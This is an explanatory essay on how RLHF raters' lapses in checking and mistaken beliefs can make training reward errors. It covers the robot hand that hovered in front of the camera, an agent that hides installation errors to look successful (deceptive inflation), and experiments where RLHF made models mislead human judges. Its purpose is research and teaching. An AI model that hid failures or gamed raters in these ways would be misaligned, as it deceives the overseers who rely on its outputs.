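A mistaken AI suggestion to a radiologist affects one patient's diagnosis. In RLHF, the model is trained on raters' judgments of its own replies, so if raters overlook a type of error, the model can make it more often.

Suppose raters compare a plain, correct reply with a polished one that contains a hidden error. They choose the correct reply if they find the error and the polished one if they don't, and a check finds the error 80% of the time. Raters who check 90% of the time choose the correct reply in 72% of comparisons. Under the standard preference model, the correct reply scores 0.94 points higher than the polished one. Raters who check 40% of the time choose the correct reply in 32% of comparisons, and it scores 0.75 points lower. If raters check less than 62.5% of the time, training favours the reply with the error.

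Comparing two replies from the same model offers no protection here, because a skipped check benefits only the reply with the error.

The problem could grow as a model improves. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Raters who see a model get better may reasonably check it less, and the errors that remain will tend to be the ones they find hardest to spot.

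How far the experiments apply to RLHF depends on why people followed the suggestions. In most of them, participants saw a suggested answer and could anchor on it. A rater who compares two replies usually sees no suggested verdict, so anchoring should matter less. Trust in the model's competence can still reduce checking, but the evidence for that is weaker. Beck and colleagues tried to change people's beliefs with early errors and found no clear effect, and none of these studies trained a model on the resulting labels.

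Anchoring also occurs when raters have an AI assistant that gives its own verdict. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could remove the benefit of having a human involved. The assistant may also share the weaknesses of the model it helps to judge. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly errors coincided, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match), and found 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, and 0.41 for a human and a model. An assistant is therefore likely to miss some of the errors that the model in training makes, and raters who defer to it would reward those errors.

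## A robot hand that seemed to hold a ball: modelling what raters think happened

Even a rater who looks closely can reward a failure that the camera view hides, as happened with the simulated hand that seemed to hold a ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced Christiano and colleagues' method, reports that the robot was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera.

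The raters had a single camera view and few clues about depth, so a hand grasping a ball looked much like a hand in front of one. They approved both, and positioning the hand in front of the ball was probably far easier to learn than grasping it. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easy to judge. OpenAI gives no figures for how often raters made this mistake, so the incident is evidence that the failure can happen, but not that it is common.

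These raters were wrong about what the robot had done, which is different from being wrong about what it can do. A rater can know how clumsy the robot is and still misread a video, or overrate the robot and still see that it dropped the ball. But when raters can't see everything that happened, a mistaken belief about the robot's ability can lead them to misjudge what it did.

### How beliefs about skill fill the gaps

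Suppose two raters watch a clip in which the robot's hand covers the ball, and they can't see whether the hand is grasping the ball or hovering in front of it. An optimistic rater thinks the robot grasps the ball in 60% of its attempts and hovers in 5%. Of every 65 attempts that look like this one, the rater expects 60 to be grasps, so they are 92% sure the robot has the ball. A sceptical rater thinks the robot grasps the ball in only 2% of attempts and hovers in 5%, so they expect two grasps in every seven such clips and are 29% sure the robot has it.

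A second camera at the side would show both raters the gap between the hand and the ball, so their opinions of the robot's skill would no longer affect their ratings. Similarly, a rater who can open a record of a chatbot's web search doesn't need to guess whether the chatbot has a search tool.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their theory, a rater sees only part of what happened and assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced what they saw. The rater can arrive at these probabilities by combining what they saw with a prior belief about how the system behaves, as the two raters above did. Lang and colleagues also consider an ideal rater who knows the system's policy and its environment exactly. This rater's feedback would be right on average even if they saw nothing, because they could calculate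 the policy's expected return. Real raters lack this knowledge, which is usually why developers show them the system's behaviour.

### What training rewards when raters see only part of the events

People who rate language models often lack information about what the model did. Lang and colleagues point out that users can give a ChatGPT answer a thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages ChatGPT read. An AI agent that works on a computer may also do most of its work in the background, so the rater can judge only a log or a summary.

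A rater who is unsure what happened can still judge the average outcome:

apparent return = sum of (probability the rater gives to each course of events × its return)

Lang and colleagues assume that raters follow the standard preference model, but with apparent returns in place of true ones. The learning algorithm still treats their comparisons as based on true returns. If the same events always look the same to the rater, an algorithm with unlimited comparisons will learn the apparent return of every trajectory, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Reinforcement learning will then find the policy that looks best to the rater.

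In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the rater reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean that the agent skipped the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. The table gives invented returns and the apparent returns for a rater who considers both explanations equally likely.

| What happens | True return | Apparent return |
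|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeds | 6 | 6 |
| The agent skips the installation | 0 | −3 |
| The installation fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| The installation fails and the agent has hidden the error | −6 | −3 |

If the installation succeeds half the time, trying it openly is worth 1 point on average, and trying it with errors suppressed is worth 0. But the second option has an apparent return of 1.5, so training will favour it. A more suspicious rater, who thinks an empty log has an 80% chance of hiding a failure, would lower that apparent return to 0.6, and training would favour the open attempt. With these numbers, the rater has to be at least two-thirds sure of a hidden failure to discourage hiding. A rater who wrongly believes that the agent can't suppress errors would put the chance close to zero, which gives the agent the strongest incentive to hide its failures.

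Lang and colleagues call this result deceptive inflation. They define it by comparing the trained policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best. A trajectory's overestimation is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and its apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's. In the example, the open attempt has no overestimation, while hiding errors has an average overestimation of 1.5 points. The definition does not require the system to intend to deceive anyone.

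Raters can also underestimate a system, and training may then favour wasteful ways of proving that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan the next week, but instead spends the whole hour going through the work in detail. The adviser learns more about what the student did, but the student leaves without a plan.

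A policy shows overjustification if raters underestimate its return less, on average, than they underestimate the reference policy's, but its true return is also lower. In the second software example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which the rater dislikes reading. Suppose the installation always works and is worth 6 points, or 4 with the log. If the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, a silent installation appears to be worth 0.6 points. Training will therefore favour the log, which lowers the true return by 2 points each time.

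Too much trust causes a different problem. If the rater is 90% sure that an empty log means success, an empty log has an apparent return of 5.4 whether or not the agent did anything. Training then doesn't favour installing the software over skipping it, and if some attempts would fail with a visible error, skipping has the higher apparent return on average.

A simple equation connects the two failures:

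apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose training produces a policy that looks better than the best policy but has a lower true return. The equation can hold only if overestimation has gone up, underestimation has gone down, or both. Lang and colleagues use this to prove that such a policy must show deceptive inflation or overjustification. The proof does not establish how much harm either will do, which depends on how far appearances can differ from the truth in a particular task.

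### An early experiment with language models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's errors harder for people to spot. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they imitated a hurried rater by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

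The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows how often people approved of wrong outputs, counting only questions the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
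|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Less careful checking does not seem to be the reason, since the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. The students could read the whole program, but it was often too tangled to understand in ten minutes, so in practice they too had only a partial view.

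Later work casts doubt on how far this finding applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models had to score answers without any of the passage. Training could therefore reward a model for arguing persuasively but not for reading the passage correctly.

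Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they reintroduced the missing-text problems but kept their other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, but they did not see the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. The missing text alone therefore may not explain the original result. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the tests with people.

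Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies also shorten texts during training, and that a reward model without the passage represents a rater who has no time to read it. If so, the experiment fits Lang and colleagues' theory reasonably well, since the theory concerns feedback from someone who can't see all the relevant facts. But it is weak evidence about systems whose developers give the reward model the relevant information. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly these experiments demonstrate it.

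### Crediting approval to what the rater believed

A learning algorithm could interpret feedback differently if it were given information about what raters believe. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of their software examples, using a simulated rater and giving the algorithm that rater's beliefs. Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them, while the version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three.

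In one of these versions, the installation was likely to fail, so the agent's best choice was to skip it. But the simulated rater was 90% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure. Standard RLHF therefore trained the agent to attempt the installation openly, just to avoid suspicion. The algorithm that accounted for the rater's suspicion trained the agent to skip the installation.

The new algorithm failed in one version, where it still trained the agent to hide errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so the ratings can be used to infer only an average value for those two outcomes. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with suppressed errors therefore also fits the ratings. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted a similar ambiguity there.

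The experiment was tiny. It had only a few possible actions, and the researchers specified the rater's beliefs themselves. In a realistic task, nobody could list a rater's beliefs about every detail, and raters don't have beliefs about most details. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest modelling only beliefs about the features that matter to the rater. Lang and Forré develop this idea into a general theory.

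A feature is something about a trajectory that a rater might care about, such as whether the ball is in the hand. It has a strength, which can be 1 if the feature is present, 0 if it is absent, or something in between. The rater also places a value on it. These values enter two different sums:

true score = sum of (value of each feature × its actual strength)

score in the rater's mind = sum of (value of each feature × the strength the rater believes it has)

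Raters base their feedback on the score they believe a system earned, but a well-trained system should pursue the true score. A belief model of this kind represents what raters think has happened, whereas GeReL, the method in the coffee-delivery study, estimates what they think a robot's actions will do.

For the robot hand, suppose that raters value a grasp at 5 points and care about nothing else.

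| What happened | What the rater believes | Rating | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand grasped the ball | It grasped the ball | 5 | 5 |
| The hand hovered in front of the ball | It grasped the ball | 5 | 0 |
| The hand stayed beside the ball | It did not grasp the ball | 0 | 0 |

A standard algorithm matches the ratings with what happened. Since the hovering clip earned 5 points, it infers that people like hovering. An algorithm with a belief model matches the ratings with what the rater believed happened. In both clips that earned 5 points, the ball seemed to be in the hand, so this algorithm attributes the high ratings to grasping. When it scores what actually happened, the hovering clip gets 0 because the hand never grasped the ball.

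The approach also works for raters who are unsure. The optimistic rater in the earlier example was 92% confident of a grasp and would give the clip about 4.6 points, while the sceptical rater was 29% confident and would give it about 1.4. A standard algorithm would treat this gap as a difference in taste or noise. An algorithm given both raters' beliefs would explain both ratings with a single value of 5 points for a grasp.

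In this way, a system could learn from cases that raters understand and apply what it has learned to cases they don't. Lang and Forré give the example of a security vulnerability that a rater fails to detect in a piece of code. Suppose the rater notices vulnerabilities in some simple programs and takes off 20 points for each. The system can learn this penalty and apply it to a complicated program in which the rater missed a vulnerability. But if the rater has never noticed one, the ratings contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are.

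### When the ratings fit several sets of values

Even if we know exactly what raters believe, we may still be uncertain about what they value. For example, suppose the robot's task is to grasp the ball and lift it, and raters always assume that a lift followed if they see a grasp, and that there was no lift if they don't. They give 8 points to a clip if they believe both happened, and 0 to any other clip.

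These ratings reveal that the two values add up to 8, but not how to divide the total.

| Value of the grasp | Value of the lift | Rating when raters believe both happened | True score of a grasp without a lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help, because every row predicts the same ratings. But the rows give different scores to a clip in which the robot really grasps the ball without lifting it, so the algorithm cannot score that clip.

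This can affect what the robot learns to do. Suppose it can hold the ball safely on the table, or try to lift it and succeed half the time. If it fails, it drops the ball and earns nothing, so trying to lift is worth 4 points on average. The ratings fit perfectly whether a grasp is worth 5 points or 1, but holding the ball is the better choice only if a grasp is worth 5.

A single clip from a better angle could show how much raters value the grasp and the lift separately. If they see clearly that the robot has grasped the ball without lifting it and give the clip 5 points, then the lift must be worth 3. Without such a clip, a developer might assume that raters value the two equally, at 4 points each. But if the true values are 5 and 3, the algorithm will undervalue a plain grasp by 1 point, and the developer cannot detect the error from the ratings.

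### Complete and covering belief models

The ambiguity would be harmless if the robot always lifted the ball after grasping it. No real clip would then contain a grasp without a lift, so the algorithm would need only the total of 8. The uncertainty about values matters only if it affects the score of something that can really happen.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when any two sets of values that predict the same feedback also give the same true scores to all possible trajectories. The model in the robot example is incomplete because moving 3 points from the lift to the grasp leaves every rating unchanged but raises the score of a grasp without a lift. If the feedback consists of comparisons, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the feedback and doesn't count as an ambiguity.

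Completeness is useful only if the model is also accurate, and developers are unlikely to know which features raters have in mind. Lang and Forré therefore introduce a weaker requirement called covering. A candidate model covers the rater's true belief model if, whatever the rater's values are, some set of values in the candidate model would produce both the rater's feedback and the true scores. The candidate model does not have to use the same features as the rater.

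For example, raters may care about how far the ball rises, while the candidate model records only its starting and final heights. If each centimetre of rise is worth 1 point, the candidate model can add 1 point per centimetre of final height and subtract 1 point per centimetre of starting height. This gives the correct true score from the actual heights, and the correct rating from the heights the rater believes the ball had. A model that recorded only the final height would fail if the starting height varied.

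If a model is both complete and covering, the algorithm can get the correct scores from any values that fit the feedback, without identifying how the rater actually thinks. Covering guarantees that at least one set of fitting values gives the correct scores, and completeness guarantees that all fitting sets give the same scores.

The two requirements conflict because adding features makes a model more likely to cover the rater's beliefs, but each new feature creates another possible explanation for the same ratings. In the robot example, a model with a single feature for "grasped and lifted" would have no ambiguity, but it could not represent a rater who values a grasp on its own. Separate features for the grasp and the lift could represent that rater, but the developer would again be uncertain how to divide the 8 points between them.

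Lang and colleagues proved that if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the model of raters' beliefs lead to only small errors in the learned returns. But their bound on the errors in the returns becomes looser as the situation gets closer to being ambiguous.

Suppose raters are certain they saw a grasp in both of two clips, but are certain of a lift in only the first and 90% sure of one in the second. If they value a grasp at 5 points and a lift at 3, they rate the clips 8 and 7.7. The algorithm can calculate the value of the lift by dividing the difference in ratings, 0.3, by the difference in confidence, 0.1, which gives 3. If it wrongly uses 95% as the raters' confidence in the second clip, it divides by 0.05 and gets 6, leaving only 2 points for the grasp. An error of five percentage points in the raters' assumed confidence therefore doubles the estimated value of the lift and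 more than halves that of the grasp. Clips in which raters clearly see a grasp without a lift would make the estimates much less sensitive to such errors.

### Building belief models from large AI models

Someone might be able to write a covering model by hand for a robot and a ball, but not for an agent that edits thousands of files. Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Such models already represent a great many features internally, and some of these features or combinations of them may correspond to what raters care about.

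The foundation model would process both the full record of each trajectory and the rater's partial view of it. Its internal features for the full record would represent what happened, and those for the partial view would represent what the rater believes happened. The learning algorithm would look for values that predict the ratings from the partial-view features, then use the same values to score the full-record features. For the robot hand, the full record could include the exact positions of the fingers and the ball, and the partial view would be the video.

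This assumes that the foundation model's features are rich enough to express whatever raters care about, and that the same combination of features has the same meaning whether the model processes the full record or the video. For example, a combination that represents a grasp in the full record must represent a believed grasp in the video. The model must also reproduce raters' mistakes. A foundation model that is better than people at judging depth might detect the hover in the video, and the algorithm would then wrongly attribute the raters' approval to hovering. Prompting the model to judge like a typical rater is meant to prevent this, but may not work.

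The foundation model also has to be right about what happened. If it processes the full record and still concludes, as the raters did, that the hand grasped the ball when it only hovered, it will give the clip a high score. Reinforcement learning could make such mistakes more common, because a policy can earn a high score by causing them. Access to the full record helps with a simulated robot, because the computer stores every position. It helps less with a long mathematical argument, because the rater may already have the whole text and still miss the flaw.

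Raters are harder to model because they have different beliefs about what the system can do, so two people can watch the same video and reach different conclusions. A model of a typical rater would fit neither the optimistic rater nor the sceptical one in the earlier example. Developers could ask raters what they expect of the system and include the answers in the prompt, although this would make giving feedback more work.

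The proposal remains untested, and the four small software examples are the closest thing to an experiment. *RLHS* (2026) tests a related remedy in which raters see simulated outcomes of an AI adviser's recommendations before they give feedback. The method produced better-aligned advice than standard RLHF on shopping, restaurants and courses. But it gives raters more information, so its success does not show that an algorithm can model the beliefs of raters who lack that information.

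The robot hand would make a good first test. Researchers could collect ratings of videos without the depth lines, keep a full record of each attempt, and ask raters after each clip whether they thought the robot had the ball. They could train one reward function in the standard way, a second using the raters' answers as the belief model, and a third using a foundation model's predictions of those answers. If the third rewarded hovering but the second did not, the error would come from the foundation model's predictions. If the second also rewarded hovering, the problem would lie in the theory's account of how beliefs turn into ratings, or in what the raters reported.

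## Can ratings alone separate values from beliefs?

In the robot-hand example, the ratings left some of the raters' values uncertain even when the developer knew exactly what the raters believed. Developers usually have to infer the beliefs too, so even more combinations of values and beliefs fit the ratings.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a short path along an edge, worth 10 points, or by a long path away from the edge, worth 8. A fall would subtract 10 points, but the robot never falls. One rater, Ana, wrongly thinks it has a 30% chance of falling, so she values the short path at 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 7. Another rater, Ben, knows that the path is safe but dislikes having the robot near an edge, so he subtracts 3 points and also values the short path at 7. Under the standard preference model, each of them chooses the long path 73% of the time.

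If Ana learned that the robot never falls, she would want it to take the shortcut. Ben already knows this and still prefers the long path. Taking the long path loses Ana 2 points per trip, while taking the shortcut loses Ben 1 point. Their choices between these two paths don't show which of them the robot is working for. This is an identifiability problem, meaning that the available data can't single out one explanation, however much of it a developer collects.

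Many other raters would make the same choices. If p is the chance of a fall that a rater expects and d is how many points they take off for being near an edge, the developer can learn from the choices only that 10p + d = 3. The short path is right for a rater whose d is below 2, which means that their p is above 10%. The developer therefore needs to know only whether p is above or below 10%, but can't tell from the choices.

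### Any values can fit any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, a rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the person's false beliefs, biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

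The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching them longer cannot help. The same argument applies to ratings, because someone who gives the long path five stars may like it, or may hate it and use the scale backwards.

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some of the simplest explanations are useless.

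| What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Always does what we observed |
| Gains a point for doing what we observed | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Loses a point for doing what we observed | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. These three explanations contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but do not prove it, and their results depend on using a reasonable programming language.

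Another part of their argument doesn't need that step. Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour can be changed so that the person's values are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of those reversed values. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who wants the robot to succeed from someone who wants it to fail and always chooses badly.

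Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learning algorithm needs "normative assumptions" that observation alone cannot supply. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some such assumptions.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows how much an assumption about people's planning can matter when inferring their goals. In one experiment, a neural network learned to infer both the goals and the planning of simulated people who moved around a grid. When training started from the assumption that these people planned well, plans based on the inferred rewards earned 86% of the maximum reward on average. Without this assumption, they earned 3%.

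### Fixing how people produce ratings

Gong and Zhang, whose method GeReL infers values and beliefs from ratings, reply that the impossibility result applies only if we don't know how people turn values and beliefs into ratings. GeReL assumes a fixed formula for this, which rules out the possibility that someone is using the scale backwards. Gong and Zhang concede that having to learn beliefs makes the remaining ambiguity worse. They know of no solution except to build in assumptions about which values and beliefs are likely.

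The reply is correct, but it doesn't help with Ana and Ben, who both turn values and beliefs into choices in the same way. A false belief can also have the same effect as a strange planner. Gong and Zhang's simulated raters who thought the controls were reversed approved of "down" when they wanted the robot to go up. A rater who understands the controls and wants the robot to go down would also approve of "down". GeReL can distinguish these two kinds of rater only by how strongly they approve in different squares, or by its starting assumptions.

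Fixing the formula also carries a risk: if people don't follow it, the true explanation may not be among those that GeReL considers.

Even knowing a rater's beliefs may not be enough to infer her values. Suppose a developer knows that Ana expects a fall 30% of the time. She could be taking off 10 points for a fall, or she could be indifferent to falls and, like Ben, take off 3 points for being near the edge. Given her beliefs, both penalties lower the expected score by 3 points. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes the general form of this ambiguity: moving reward from one outcome of an action to another doesn't change which policies are better, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. The ambiguity is harmless if the rater's probabilities are correct, but Ana's are wrong. On a path where the robot never falls, the fall penalty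 takes off nothing, while the edge penalty takes off 3 points per trip.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

One way to find out what people believe is to watch them pursue a known goal. The algorithm in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) looks for beliefs about how the controls work that would make the person's actions a sensible way to reach that goal. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

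The algorithm needs to observe people pursuing more than one goal to infer their beliefs. If someone always heads for the same square, everything they do fits the belief that every button leads there. That belief no longer fits once the person presses different buttons for different goals. Reddy and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated users who had mixed up the controls on a 7-by-7 grid, and found that it inferred their beliefs more accurately as the number of goals increased. It was also more accurate when users confused the controls in the same way everywhere than when the confusion varied from square to square.

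In principle, the algorithm can also work when the goals are unknown, but Reddy and colleagues found that not knowing the goals usually made the right beliefs too hard to learn. They also tested a version of SERD, which estimates rewards and beliefs together. The rewards it learned were better than random but much worse than those learned with their two-step method.

Twelve people then played a lunar landing game with nine possible landing sites. They often crashed, and their actions suited a slower game than the one they were playing. A program used this finding to estimate where each player wanted the lander to go next, and chose the controls that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

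This is good evidence that the estimate was useful, but weaker evidence that it described what players believed. A player with slow reactions might also play as though the game were slower, even if they understood its speed. The assistance reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which could help players whatever they believed.

The same idea could work with ratings. A developer could tell Ana and Ben to count only the points for arriving and for falling. Ana would still value the short path at 7 and choose the long one most of the time. Ben would value the short path at 10 and usually choose it. The developer could then use what this revealed about Ana's beliefs to interpret her ordinary ratings. This would work only if Ben could set aside his dislike of edges, and if Ana's expectations were the same in both tasks.

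### Showing raters the outcome

A clip contains more information than a plan because it shows what happened. If Ana sees the robot walk the whole short path without falling and judges the clip by its result, she gives it the full 10 points, while Ben gives it 7. If the clip stops just before the edge, they both expect 7 points, so the clip doesn't separate them.

Marklund and Van Roy studied how well different preference models separate goals from beliefs. They considered raters who count only the rewards in a clip, raters who judge each decision against the best one available, and raters who add the future reward they expect to the rewards in the clip. The table shows whether an algorithm with unlimited comparisons would learn a reward function that matches the raters' goals.

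| What raters judge | Algorithm assumes rewards in the clip | Algorithm assumes quality of decisions | Algorithm assumes rewards in the clip plus expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Quality of decisions | Only if raters' beliefs are correct | Only if raters' beliefs are correct | Only if raters' beliefs are correct |
| Rewards in the clip plus expected future | Not always | Not always | Yes |

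Ignoring raters' expectations can make the worse of two actions look better. Suppose a rater compares clips of two actions. The first action earns 0 points and the second earns 0.5, but the rater expects to gain 1 point after the first clip ends and to lose 1 after the second. The totals are 1 and −0.5, so the rater tends to choose the first clip. If developers show this pair often enough, an algorithm that counts only the rewards within the clips will rank the first action higher.

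The model in the last column does best, but it fails if misinformed raters judge decisions. Ana might see a safe crossing as a reckless gamble that succeeded and still value it at 7. None of the three models would then recover her goals. The results depend on an assumption about how people judge, so they don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann.

The model also treats a rater's expectations as fixed. After watching ten safe crossings, Ana would probably begin to doubt that the robot falls 30% of the time. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their model to raters who are uncertain and learn from the clips.

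### Asking what people expect

*Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (Sreedharan and Mechergui, 2024) deals with a related problem, in which a user writes the reward function instead of rating behaviour. The user chooses rewards that would produce the results they want if the robot worked as they imagine. If it works differently, the same rewards may produce different results. For example, a user who thinks a robot can't jump onto a table may not bother to penalise it for doing so.

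Sreedharan and Mechergui prove that sometimes no single reward function produces the expected results both in the robot the user imagines and in the real one. In such cases, searching for the user's "true" reward function can't solve the problem. They propose that the robot instead try to meet the user's expectations about which situations it will reach and which it will avoid, or recognise that it can't.

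Their algorithm takes the user's beliefs about the robot as given and works out which plans would be best if those beliefs were true. The user can't have meant to forbid a situation that one of these plans passes through, or to require a situation that one of them misses. This narrows down what the user could have intended, and the algorithm then asks the user questions to learn more.

In Ana's case, the wording of the question would matter. If the robot asked "May I walk along the edge?", both she and Ben might say no. They would answer differently if it asked "Would you mind if I walked along the edge, provided I couldn't fall?" The algorithm also needs the user's beliefs as input, and Sreedharan and Mechergui suggest getting them with methods such as GeReL or the one by Reddy and colleagues. GeReL has the ambiguity problem described above, and Reddy and colleagues' method needs tasks with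 known goals.

A simpler option is to ask raters what they believe, as Gong and Zhang did in a questionnaire before their participants rated the coffee robot. Ana would say the robot has a 30% chance of falling (p = 0.3), and Ben would say it has none (p = 0). If the developer also knew that both took off 10 points for a fall, the equation 10p + d = 3 would give d = 0 for Ana and d = 3 for Ben.

Rough answers could still leave it unclear which path is right. A rater who calls a fall "unlikely" may mean 5% or 20%, which would give a d of 2.5 or 1. The long path is right in the first case and the short path in the second. Answers are also behaviour, so interpreting them requires assuming that people report their beliefs honestly and accurately. That assumption seems more plausible than most alternatives, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change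 with something as small as the order of the questions.

### When the assumed beliefs are wrong

In practice, every method has to rely on a model of people that is at least partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can remove all such errors, except possibly in very narrow settings, so developers need to know which errors they can tolerate.

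Their 2022 paper gives an exact condition for this. Applied to false beliefs, it means an algorithm can safely treat raters as well informed if they choose as well-informed people with equivalent values would. Values can count as equivalent if, for example, they make the same policies best. Ana chooses like a well-informed person who dislikes edges. That person would want the long path, but Ana's own values favour the short one, so the algorithm can't safely ignore her error.

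A smaller error might not change the robot's choice. If Ana thought the chance of a fall was only 15%, she would value the short path at 8.5 and still prefer it to the long one. The algorithm would learn a penalty of 1.5 points for edges, but the robot would take the right path. On another map, where the long path was worth 9, the same penalty would make the robot take the wrong path.

Hong and colleagues, who proved a conditional bound on reward errors, also give a bound for false beliefs about dynamics. The difference between people's actual behaviour and the model's prediction is at most a multiple of the largest error in people's beliefs. This bound is very loose. With four possible actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9, it is 800 times the error.

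Their experiments are more encouraging. In grid worlds where simulated people underestimated how often a move would go wrong, the error in the inferred rewards grew less than proportionally with the error in predicted behaviour. But their guarantee doesn't cover cases like Ana and Ben's, because it assumes this kind of ambiguity doesn't occur.

A false belief can even be useful if the algorithm accounts for it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give an example with two rewards near a hole. A sensible person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their action doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An algorithm that correctly models the person as an optimist can therefore learn more about their preferences than it could from someone with accurate beliefs.

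### When a correction is worse than none

Shah and colleagues tested what happens when an algorithm assumes the wrong thing about how people plan, or tries to learn it. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which a move sometimes went sideways. Overconfident people thought this happened less often than it did, and underconfident people thought it happened more often. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a plan earned when it was based on the rewards the algorithm inferred.

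| Simulated person | Exact planner, no correction | Neural network, assumes perfect choices | Neural network, assumes noisy choices | Neural network, learns from known goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 98.1% | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% |
| Underconfident | 98.9% | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% |
| Accurate beliefs, noisy choices | 8.7% | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
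| Overconfident, noisy choices | 8.7% | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% |

Ignoring overconfidence did almost no harm when it was the person's only flaw. Learning to correct for it did much more harm, because the neural network planned less accurately than the exact method. Assuming noise that wasn't there also lowered the score, but ignoring real noise lowered it drastically. The network that learned from known goals averaged 89.5% across all 12 kinds of simulated people, the best result of any method, so learning was a good choice when the type of error was unknown.

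These tasks may have made it unusually easy to infer what a person values. Shah and colleagues suggest that an algorithm can identify the best square from where a person stops, even if they took a strange route, as long as they eventually reach it. Ana's false belief changes which path she chooses, so her choices don't reveal what she values in the same way.

Correcting for beliefs can backfire, as the edge path shows. Suppose a rater has no dislike of edges but expects a 10% chance of a fall, so they value the short path at 9. Without a correction, the algorithm learns a 1-point penalty for edges. If it assumes the rater expects a 30% chance, it adds back 3 points and infers that the rater likes edges by 2 points. The robot would then choose an edge path worth 7 over a safe path worth 8. In this example, the correction increases the error whenever the assumed chance of a fall is more than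 twice the one the rater expects.

A correction can also harm people who never held the false belief. If a developer assumes that everyone fears a 30% chance of a fall, the robot takes the short path for Ben as well as for Ana, and Ben loses 1 point per trip. Without the correction, the robot takes the long path and Ana loses 2 points per trip. The correction therefore reduces the average loss only if more than a third of raters are like Ana, and the developer can't determine whether that is true from raters' choices between the two paths.

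## Correcting raters' beliefs instead of modelling them

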